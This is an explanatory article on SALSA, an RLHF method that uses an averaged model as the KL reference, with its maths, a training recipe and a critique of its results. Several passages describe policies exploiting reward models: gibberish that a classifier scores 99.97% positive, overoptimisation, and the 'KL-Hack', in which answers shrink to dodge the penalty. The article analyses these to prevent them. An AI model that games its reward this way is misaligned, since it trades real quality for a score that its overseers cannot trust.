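# SALSA: using an averaged model as the reference in reinforcement learning from human feedback

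## What the reference model does in RLHF and what SALSA changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. During training, the model loses more reward the further it moves from a second, frozen language model, called the reference model. The reference is usually a single fine-tuned model. SALSA (Soup-based Alignment Learning for Stronger Adaptation) is a variant of RLHF that instead uses the weight-by-weight average of two fine-tuned models.

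Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues introduced the method in *SALSA*, a November 2024 preprint from the University of Maryland and Apple. The same work appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on fine-tuning under the title *Model Soup for Better RLHF*.

### The three stages of RLHF

After pre-training, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with text about executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, trains the model to answer questions. The result is called the SFT model. In the second stage, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score.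 In the third stage, the SFT model becomes the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. SALSA uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as this algorithm.

### What the penalty prevents and what it costs

The third stage does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

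where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers that the policy itself writes, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Its unit is the nat: an answer that the policy writes about 2.7 times as often as the reference would counts for one nat. To estimate it, Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, samples an answer, scores each token under both models and adds up the differences. Because only the policy's own answers count, the policy can drop some of the reference's habits fairly cheaply, while it pays a lot for text that the reference would almost never produce.

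Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried leaving the penalty out. Their policy continued passages from novels, and its reward came from a classifier trained to recognise positive reviews. Whatever the passage, the policy ended up writing strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced a different kind of gibberish. So the penalty keeps text readable by pulling the policy towards a model of natural language, which encouraging variety alone doesn't do.

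There are really two problems here. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that pure reward maximisation would collapse the policy onto the single best-scoring answer even if the reward model were perfect. And reward models are not perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this matters by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, roughly following

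$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. Past the peak, the policy is mostly exploiting the smaller model's mistakes.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty strength $\beta$, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty halted the policy earlier on the same curve of score against distance, much as stopping the run early would have, though they warn that this could be sensitive to training settings. In these runs, the reference was the policy's starting point, so the experiment leaves open whether a different reference would put the policy on a better curve. SALSA tries to exploit that possibility.

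The price of the penalty is unclaimed reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a policy ought to go, given how much preference data went into the reward model. In their model the gain in true reward over the reference is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence in nats, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A budget much below $\log(pM)$ leaves improvement on the table, and one much above it risks over-optimising against the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to buy room: twice as many comparisons justify only about 0.7 nats more.

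Lambert notes that two recent models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, use no KL penalty to a reference, and that rewards from checkable results are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores. SALSA applies when the reward is a learned model's estimate, where the KL penalty is still useful.

### Changing the reference changes the target

The objective has an exact best solution, at least for an idealised policy that can represent any distribution over answers:

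$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Take the reference's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) covers any reward function and any reference. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

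$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right) - \log Z(x).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, the choice of reference matters because the same evidence leads to different conclusions from different priors.

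A made-up example with three answers shows how much. Suppose one answer is plain (reward 0), one is good (reward 1), and one is gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores at 4. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.799, 0.2 and 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 54.6, which gives 0.799, 0.544 and 0.055. Dividing these by their total, about 1.397, gives the first row below. The other rows change either $\beta$ or the reference.

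| Reference: plain / good / gibberish | β | Ideal policy: plain / good / gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9% / 20% / 0.1% | 1 | 57% / 39% / 4% |
| 79.9% / 20% / 0.1% | 0.5 | 15% / 28% / 57% |
| 49.9% / 50% / 0.1% | 1 | 26% / 71% / 3% |
| 49% / 50% / 1% | 1 | 20% / 57% / 23% |

Halving $\beta$ moves most of the probability to the gibberish and makes the good answer less likely. Switching to a reference that already favours the good answer raises that answer's probability to 71% and leaves the gibberish about as likely as before. This illustrates the argument for SALSA. But the last row shows that the new reference must be better without also being more likely to produce answers the reward model misjudges. Even a rise from 0.1% to 1% in the reference's probability of the gibberish does a lot of damage.

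The formula doesn't include the policy's starting weights, so two runs with the same reward, $\beta$ and reference have the same target wherever they begin. But real runs stop short of that target. In one task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal reward, their policies still scored well below it after two million training samples, and longer training closed most of the gap. The starting point can therefore still affect the result of a finite run.

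### Model soups

SALSA builds its better reference model with an older technique, weight averaging. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the weights of several versions. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running any one of those versions.

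The main tests were on image classification. Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, the best scored 80.38% on the ImageNet benchmark. A plain average of all 72 scored slightly less, 79.97%. A "greedy" soup, which adds models one at a time and keeps only those that don't hurt accuracy on held-out data, kept five models and scored 81.03%. On five collections of images unlike the training set, the plain average scored 51.45% and the greedy soup 50.75%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model. The evidence on text was weaker. With BERT, a small language model, the greedy soup gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two classification tasks and nothing on two others.

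It is a bit odd that averaging weights works. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the midpoint between two good networks need not be good, and often it isn't. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the average of two ImageNet models trained from scratch did no better than chance, even though both had started from the same random weights.

Models that share pre-training can perform well along the straight line between their weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found a barrier of poor performance between models trained from random starting points, whereas performance could even rise midway between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, including when the two had learned from different kinds of images. Researchers usually picture error as height in a landscape, where pre-training puts the model in a wide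 basin and separate fine-tuning runs end at different spots on its floor. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise describes low-error straight lines as typical of models that share their early training, or whose neurons have been rearranged to match. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) relies on this pattern to average reward models.

A shared basin explains why the average of the two models isn't bad, but not why it should be better than either one. The evidence for that is mostly a plot of the error. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice and mapped the error on the plane through the two resulting models and their common starting point. The lowest error was at none of these three points. Averaging also helped more when the two runs had moved away from the start in more different directions. Varying the learning rate, data augmentation or random seed can produce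 such differences, and SALSA's two SFT models differ only in their random seed.

Two SFT models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model will probably average well, but it's worth checking because there are known exceptions. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate can leave a loss barrier between the two models. Averaging may also be less reliable for language than for images. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that on language tasks, different fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model may end up in different basins within a small set.

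### SALSA's one change

SALSA needs two SFT models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Call their weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta_{\text{other}}$. The soup is

$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{other}},$$

where the mixing weight $\alpha$ is normally 0.5, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soup}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

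SALSA leaves the reward model and PPO unchanged. The policy still starts from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, one of the two models averaged into the soup, but the penalty now measures its divergence from the soup. In standard PPO this divergence is zero at the first step, so the penalty has no effect until the policy has moved. In SALSA it is positive from the start (unless $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and the soup behave identically), so the penalty pulls the policy towards the soup before it has learned anything from the reward. By the formula above, the optimal policy is now a reward-weighted version of the soup.

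Chegini and colleagues argue that a single frozen reference traps the policy in "a narrow region of the parameter space". They call the soup "more flexible and better located", and say it lets the policy move further in KL divergence and search more promising regions without losing stability. These are separate claims, and they are not equally well supported.

"Better located" has a clear meaning: the soup's own answers earn more reward than those of either ingredient, before any reinforcement learning. If that's true, the benefit follows almost directly. The first half of the proof by Aouad and colleagues carries over to any reference whose answers have rewards no more widely spread than a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and it gives

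$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

For the same divergence $K$ and the same spread, a reference with a higher average reward raises the ceiling by exactly the difference in average reward. But no result in the soup literature guarantees that a soup will have a higher average reward. *Model soups* measured accuracy at classifying images and short texts, which is different from the score a reward model gives a long written answer.

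The claim that SALSA searches more widely is harder to make precise. Like standard PPO, SALSA penalizes the policy's distance from a single reference model, in this case the soup, and measures that distance in the probabilities of answers. The intuition behind the claim is instead about the space of weights, where the policy could stay near any point on the line between the two SFT models rather than near one end. The objective doesn't include that line, and in both methods $\beta$ controls how far the policy can move from the reference. A wider search therefore has to mean that the soup allows a smaller $\beta$ before the text degrades, which only training runs can show.

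## How to run SALSA and how it fails

SALSA follows the usual stages of RLHF but adds a second fine-tuning run at the beginning and averages the weights of the two fine-tuned models before the reinforcement learning. Chegini and colleagues tried it on three open models: Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion weights each, and Gemma-2B, which has about two billion. They ran every stage in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for fine-tuning language models.

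### The recipe

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model twice on UltraChat-200k, a collection of example conversations. Change only the random seed, and keep both SFT models.
2. Train a reward model on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with better and worse answers. The reward model starts as a copy of an SFT model, with a new final layer that turns the last token's embedding into a single number. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises $-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
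3. Average the two SFT models weight by weight and freeze the result.
4. Run PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, with $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ as the policy's starting point and the frozen soup as the reference.

| Stage | Learning rate | Batch size | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (both runs) | 2.5e-5 | 8; 16 for Gemma-2B | warm-up ratio 0.03; at most 2,048 tokens |
| Reward model | 2e-5 | 8 | AdamW optimiser; weight decay 0.001; linear learning-rate decay |
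| PPO | 2e-6; 1e-7 for Gemma-2B | 8 | 2 epochs; initial β of 0.01 (0.2 for standard PPO) |

The paper gives a number of epochs only for PPO. That number, two, could mean two passes over the prompts or two rounds of updates on each batch of answers, which is what TRL's `ppo_epochs` setting controls.

In code, SALSA differs from standard PPO by one argument. The trainer described in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL version 0.11.4, accepts a reference model as `ref_model`. If the user leaves it out, the trainer builds a reference from the policy itself and runs standard PPO without any error message. The user can detect this mistake from the KL divergence on the first batch, which should be clearly above zero in SALSA and about zero in standard PPO.

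SALSA requires one extra SFT run. Averaging the weights takes almost no time, and you can then move the second SFT model to disk, since PPO uses only the averaged model as its reference. PPO takes as much memory as it does with an ordinary SFT reference, because it still loads one policy, one reference model and one reward model. Penalising the policy against two SFT models separately would require a second reference in memory, which takes about 14 GB for a seven-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight.

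### The penalty before training starts

Chegini and colleagues don't work out how large SALSA's starting penalty is, but the objective allows an estimate. The KL divergence between a model and a slightly altered copy is zero when the alteration is zero, and it can't be negative. It therefore has no slope at that point and grows roughly with the square of the alteration. The soup lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ to $\theta_{\text{other}}$, so for two SFT models that are close together

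$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soup}}) \approx \alpha^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{other}}).$$

Suppose the two SFT models differ by 0.08 nats per token (an invented figure). Their equal-weight average is then about 0.02 nats per token from the policy's starting point, or 6 nats over a 300-token answer. At the start of reinforcement learning, the KL penalty therefore lowers the reward by 1.2 units if β is 0.2, but by only 0.06 if β is 0.01.

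How large 1.2 units is depends on the scale of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of one, and on that scale 1.2 units would be more than a standard deviation. Chegini and colleagues don't mention rescaling theirs, so their values of β may not carry over to another reward model.

### Choosing the mixing weight and the number of models

The evidence for an equal average comes from Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions. Chegini and colleagues varied α, chose the best β for each value, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers with those of standard PPO. The adjusted win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, rose towards α = 0.5 and fell beyond it. At α = 1, where the reference is the other SFT model alone, the win rate was 43.07%, worse than standard PPO.

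The paper attributes this to the policy ending up in a low-reward region near $\theta_{\text{other}}$. But standard PPO also keeps the policy near a single SFT model, and $\theta_{\text{other}}$ should be about as good a reference as $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ unless the second seed was unlucky. The mismatch between the policy's starting point and its reference seems a more likely cause. By the estimate above, the starting penalty at α = 1 is four times what it is at α = 0.5 for the same β. The policy also has to spend part of its training moving from one SFT model towards another that is no better.

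This also suggests that the best α is a compromise. If the soup's answers earn the most reward near the midpoint, that favours 0.5, while the starting penalty favours a smaller value. Sampling error on 500 questions with many ties is a little over one percentage point, so the sweep clearly separates 0.5 from 1 but can't locate the peak precisely. The sweep covers only one model and one benchmark, but 0.5 is still a sensible default.

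Adding more SFT models to the soup seems to help. With Llama2-7B, the win rate rose with the number of models averaged, though Chegini and colleagues used two in their main experiments to save compute and left soups of more than three for later work. Each additional model requires another SFT run but no more memory during PPO. It also raises the starting penalty slightly. If all the SFT models are equally far apart, then under the same approximation the penalty against an equal average of $n$ models is $(n-1)/2n$ times the divergence between any two of them. This factor is a quarter for two models and a third for three, and it never exceeds a half.

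### The penalty coefficient

The two methods differ most in β, which is 0.01 for SALSA and 0.2 for standard PPO. Chegini and colleagues say they chose the value with the highest win rate for each method, but they don't list the other values they tried.

They also call these numbers "initial" coefficients, so β probably changed during training. The trainer in TRL 0.11.4 has a setting called `init_kl_coef`, with a default of 0.2, and it adapts β during training by default. *Major and breaking changes*, the release notes for TRL 0.12.0, record the removal of this trainer, and its replacement uses a single fixed coefficient. Both the word "initial" and the value 0.2 fit the older trainer, and the paper doesn't mention turning adaptation off.

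Adaptive control goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who found that runs with the same β but different seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference. They set a target for the KL divergence, raised β when the policy was beyond it, and lowered β when the policy was short of it. PyTorch's documentation includes code for the variant with a "horizon", which slows the changes down. With TRL's defaults, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000, the update after a batch of $n$ answers is

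$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{6}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right).$$

With batches of 8, the controller can change β by at most 0.016% per batch. Over 10,000 answers, β can rise by about 22% or fall by about 18%, and a 20-fold change would take about 150,000 answers. The controller is therefore too slow to correct a run that goes wrong early, but it can change β substantially over a long run. Standard PPO starts with zero divergence, which pushes β down from 0.2 at first. A SALSA policy with β at 0.01 could soon be more than 6 nats from the soup, which would push β up. If the controller was on, the two methods' coefficients may have ended up much less than a factor of 20 apart.

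Anyone repeating the experiment today will probably use a fixed β. The default in the current version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* is 0.05, which is between the two values in the paper. Lambert describes a small constant β as normal practice among developers who still use the penalty. The trainer also limits answers to 53 tokens by default, which is far too short for a chat model.

The evidence for using a smaller coefficient with SALSA is a single comparison. At β = 0.01, Chegini and colleagues found that standard PPO ended up producing gibberish, while SALSA achieved its best win rate. They take this as confirmation that a policy can safely move further from an averaged model than from a single SFT model.

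This evidence is fairly thin. The paper prints one gibberish answer, gives no KL measurements for either run, and reports no standard PPO run with β between 0.01 and 0.2. The result also doesn't obviously follow from the objective. Both SFT models learned from the same conversations, so their average should assign real gibberish about as low a probability as either model does, and the penalty for writing it should be similar. The soup may make training more stable, but one collapse and one success could also be luck, given how much seeds mattered for Ziegler and colleagues.

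### Why a large coefficient empties the answers

SALSA may also need a small β. Chegini and colleagues report that they couldn't use high values because the answers shrank towards zero length. They call this the KL-Hack and explain that an empty answer has no divergence from the reference. They don't report the β at which it begins, and they leave a remedy to future work.

The paper's explanation is incomplete, because an empty answer would also avoid the penalty in standard PPO, which worked well at β = 0.2. The penalty at the start of training could explain the difference. The rest of this argument is an inference from the objective, not a result from the paper.

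RLHF code usually applies the KL penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score once, at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describe. At the first step, extra tokens therefore add to the penalty in SALSA but not in standard PPO. In the example above, with β at 0.2, another 100 tokens add 0.4 to the penalty, so they must raise the score by at least that much to be worthwhile. At β = 0.01, they need to raise it by only 0.02.

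A little algebra shows what this does to the decision to stop. Take a point where an answer could reasonably end. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy carries on, $v$ the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $v_0$ the soup's log-odds at the same point. Let $K$ be the divergence, in nats, that the rest of the answer would add, and $\Delta r$ the amount it would add to the score. With the wording of the rest held fixed, the objective changes with $v$ at the rate

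$$p(1-p)\left[\Delta r - \beta K - \beta(v - v_0)\right].$$

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive an equation of this form for models that can decline to answer. The policy starts with nearly the same odds of stopping as the soup, so the last term is close to zero, and training at first favours stopping whenever the rest of the answer adds less than $\beta K$ to the score. As stopping becomes more common, the last term counteracts this pressure, and the two balance at $v = v_0 - K + \Delta r/\beta$.

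Suppose 200 tokens remain, so that $K$ is 4 nats, and the soup continues 95% of the time, so that $v_0$ is about 2.9. At β = 0.2, the policy is more likely to stop than to continue if the remaining text would add less than about 0.2 to the score. At β = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.01, and almost any useful paragraph would add more than that.

In this example, the shrinking would slow down before the answers disappeared. As answers get shorter, there is less penalty left to remove, and an empty answer still has a penalty of its own. If the soup gives an empty answer one time in 10,000, a policy that always gives one has a divergence of $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats, which is more than the 6 nats for a full answer. Complete collapse would need longer answers, SFT models that are further apart, or code that leaves the token that ends the answer out of the penalty. In that last case,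 an empty answer has no penalty, as Chegini and colleagues assume.

As β grows, the ideal policy approaches the soup, which writes answers of normal length and incurs no penalty, so the objective doesn't favour short answers in the long run. The policy can lower its penalty by becoming more like the soup or by writing less, and the KL-Hack happens when training teaches it to write less. Writing less is plausibly quicker to learn, since ending early mostly involves raising the probability of one token, while matching the soup involves adjustments at every token.

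Once the answers have collapsed, training may not bring them back. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies the whole expression, including the pull towards the soup, and it approaches zero as the policy stops carrying on. In practice, a policy that never writes long answers gives the algorithm none to learn from. Che and colleagues saw a similar problem in a model with 1.5 billion weights, which they rewarded for correct answers, penalised for wrong ones and gave zero for abstaining. Within ten training steps, it was abstaining on questions it could still solve. They didn't study soups, though, and their proof doesn't cover an ordinary transformer, in which the same weights determine whether it answers and what it writes.

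Other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same problem. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations, using a learned reward that was mostly negative early in training. They note that such agents commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert, because the usual set-up gives zero reward after an episode ends, which is better than more negative rewards. They solved this by also learning a reward for having finished.

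For SALSA, the closest equivalent would be to assign empty answers a low score, because the reward model was probably never trained on them and its own score for them is unreliable. A more direct remedy would be to start the policy from the soup, which makes the starting penalty zero, but Chegini and colleagues don't report trying this. Forcing a minimum answer length is risky. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the text is then no longer a pure sample from the policy, so the estimated KL divergence can become negative. A negative penalty adds to the reward, and training may increase this bonus more easily than it improves the answers.

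### What to monitor

A steady decline in answer length is the earliest sign of the KL-Hack, because RLHF normally makes answers longer, as *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found. But length can also collapse for other reasons. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a small model trained on school mathematics cut its answers drastically, in some set-ups to as few as 10 tokens, and one part of its reward rose sharply as it learned to write only digits. In the KL-Hack, the reward model's score should stall or fall while the total KL divergence drops along with the length. The total can fall simply because there is less text, so it helps to divide the KL by the number of tokens.

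TRL's `objective/rlhf_reward`, the score minus the penalty, is misleading in this situation. Hugging Face advises users to check that it keeps rising, but the KL-Hack also raises it by shrinking the penalty faster than the score. It is better to compare the raw score, logged as `objective/scores`, with answer length. The optional `missing_eos_penalty`, which lowers the score of answers that reach the length limit without ending, also needs care because it further encourages the policy to stop early.

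The KL divergence on the first batch is worth recording before any long run. Multiplying it by β gives the starting penalty, which the developer can compare with how much the reward model's scores vary between answers to the same prompt. If the two are of similar size, β is probably too high. Hugging Face's general advice to keep the KL between 0 and 10 nats doesn't apply well to SALSA, because the KL may already be above 5 nats before the policy's first update.

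When β is too low, the KL climbs quickly and the score may look excellent, so someone has to read the answers. Lambert says over-optimised models repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with special characters. TRL's current trainer prints sample answers ten times per run by default. That could easily miss a collapse as fast as the one Che and colleagues saw, so it makes sense to print them much more often at the start.

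## How strong the reported gains are

SALSA beat standard PPO in all nine comparisons that Chegini and colleagues report, across three models and three sets of questions. But most of the margins are small, and the standard PPO baseline was unusually weak.

### The head-to-head results

GPT-4-Turbo compared two models' answers to each question and picked the better one or declared a tie. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, which gives 160 comparisons. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, and UltraFeedback's test set has about 2,000. UltraFeedback also supplied the prompts for PPO, so its test prompts are the closest to what the policies trained on. The three models and the judge all date from 2023 or early 2024, and nobody knows whether the results hold for newer and larger models.

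The scores below aren't comparable with those on published leaderboards. As *SimPO* (2024) explains, Arena-Hard normally measures how often a model beats GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and in MT-Bench a judge normally rates single answers from 1 to 10. Here the opponent is always the same base model trained with standard PPO. The last two columns are calculated here from the paper's counts.

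| Model | Questions | Wins | Losses | Ties | Adjusted win rate | Wins among decided | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MT-Bench | 29 | 21 | 110 | 52.50% | 58% | 1.13 |
| Llama2-7B | Arena-Hard | 102 | 62 | 335 | 54.01% | 62% | 3.12 |
| Llama2-7B | UltraFeedback | 477 | 447 | 1,075 | 50.75% | 52% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 30 | 24 | 105 | 51.89% | 56% | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 109 | 65 | 326 | 54.40% | 63% | 3.34 |
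| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 497 | 401 | 1,102 | 52.40% | 55% | 3.20 |
| Gemma-2B | MT-Bench | 37 | 14 | 109 | 57.19% | 73% | 3.22 |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 154 | 117 | 229 | 53.70% | 57% | 2.25 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 174 | 147 | 1,660 | 50.68% | 54% | 1.51 |

On Arena-Hard with Llama2-7B, the judge preferred one answer on 164 of 499 questions, about a third, and it chose SALSA's on 102 of those, or 62%. The other 335 questions were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives SALSA 269.5 out of 499, or 54.01%.

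The paper describes the results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as "improvements of up to 57% and 54%". These figures are adjusted win rates, where 50% means no difference, so the best results are about seven and four percentage points above that.

The z column is a sign test. If two models were equally good, each decided comparison would be like a coin toss, and the gap between wins and losses would have a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. So

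$$z = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\sqrt{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}},$$

and luck alone takes z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty. Five of the nine results pass that mark: all three on Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and Gemma-2B on MT-Bench. Nine tests give luck nine chances, and the usual correction raises the bar to about 2.77. Gemma-2B on Arena-Hard then drops out, and the other four remain.

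The test slightly overstates the significance of the MT-Bench results, because the two turns of a conversation aren't independent. In the worst case, both turns would always get the same verdict, so the 160 comparisons would amount to only 80 independent ones. This would shrink z by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 3.22 to 2.28 for Gemma-2B. *SimPO* also found that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly, and attributed this partly to its small size.

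### What the sign test leaves out

The sign test can show only that one particular SALSA model writes better answers than one particular PPO model, and a different random seed might have produced a different pair of models. Chegini and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the nine results seem to come from three pairs of models. If the two methods were equally good, SALSA would come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight.

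The authors don't say which questions they used to choose β. They report the sweep over mixing weights, with the best β for each weight, on Arena-Hard, so they may have tuned on the test questions. The sampling error on Arena-Hard is about 1.3 points. If they tried five equally good settings (the number is a guess), picking the best would raise the score by up to 1.5 points through luck. Tuning could therefore explain part of SALSA's lead of roughly four points there, but probably not all of it.

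A judge may also prefer an answer because it is longer. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths, so readers can't check whether the instruction worked.

Training on UltraFeedback can greatly lengthen answers. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average answer length rose from 892 to 1,778. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with a language model as judge, the raw win rate rose by 15.3 points, but by only 6.2 after a statistical correction for length. *SimPO* suggests that Arena-Hard, which has no such correction, may favour longer answers. SALSA wins most consistently on Arena-Hard, and its much weaker penalty could have let it drift further towards long answers than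 standard PPO did. The KL-Hack favours shorter answers, though only weakly at β = 0.01.

Results also depend on which model acts as the judge. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4-Turbo on Arena-Hard, and says this change caused a large discrepancy with the results in *SimPO*. Checking SALSA with a second judge would take little work if trained models were available, but as of March 2026 the paper's Hugging Face page linked to none, so outsiders would have to repeat the training first.

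### Reward before and after training

Chegini and colleagues also averaged two SFT models in different proportions and, before any reinforcement learning, used a reward model to score the averaged models' answers to MT-Bench. The mean reward peaked about midway between the two models. With three SFT models, it was highest near the centre of the triangle between them, which fits the higher win rates they found for larger soups. This is the most direct support for their claim that the soup is "better located".

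The paper describes only one reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, so that model presumably produced these scores too. Scoring with the same reward model matters less before reinforcement learning than after it, because neither the SFT models nor the soup had yet trained against that model and could not have learned its mistakes. The soup could still write in a way that the reward model overrates, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

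The size of the effect is harder to judge because the text has no table of mean rewards. Under the bound given earlier, a policy with a divergence of 8 nats can gain up to four standard deviations of reward over its reference. An initial advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation from using the soup would be minor by comparison, but an advantage of a full standard deviation would be substantial.

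After training with Llama2-7B, SALSA's rewards are distributed toward higher values than standard PPO's. This is weak evidence that the averaged reference helps, because SALSA also started with a β one-twentieth the size of PPO's. β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, and a smaller penalty should let a policy score higher on the reward model it trains against, whatever the reference is. Some of the extra reward could also come from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

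GPT-4-Turbo's judgments are a better guide here, but they aren't fully independent of the training either. The preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Both methods therefore trained towards the preferences of a model closely related to the judge, and the method with the weaker penalty could move further towards them.

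### Standard PPO barely improved on its starting point

The paper also compares both methods with the SFT model from which they started. All figures below are adjusted win rates.

| Model | Questions | Standard PPO against SFT | SALSA against SFT | SALSA against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MT-Bench | 50.63% | 52.50% | 52.50% |
| Llama2-7B | Arena-Hard | 50.60% | 54.70% | 54.01% |
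| Llama2-7B | UltraFeedback | 50.65% | 52.23% | 50.75% |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 51.56% | 55.94% | 51.89% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 50.40% | 55.70% | 54.40% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 50.13% | 51.93% | 52.40% |
| Gemma-2B | MT-Bench | 51.88% | 56.88% | 57.19% |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 50.51% | 53.80% | 53.70% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 53.70% | 54.32% | 50.68% |

For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the paper reports 50.65% for standard PPO, but its counts of 455 wins, 450 losses and 1,095 ties give 50.13%. The reported figure matches the one for Llama2-7B, so it is probably a copying error.

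By the same sign test, standard PPO clearly beat the SFT model it started from in only one of the nine cases, Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback (z = 7.3), where SALSA's lead over standard PPO is also smallest. In the other eight, standard PPO had hardly improved on the SFT model, so beating it meant little more than beating the SFT model. Gemma-2B on Arena-Hard is an extreme example. Standard PPO and the SFT model tied in 451 of 494 comparisons, so they were nearly interchangeable, and SALSA's record was almost the same against one (154 wins, 117 losses) as against the other (154 wins, 116 losses).

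Chegini and colleagues attribute the weak baseline to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard lying outside the training distribution, where they say basic PPO does little better than SFT and the soup's robustness helps. But standard PPO did no better on UltraFeedback with Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, even though those prompts come from its training distribution.

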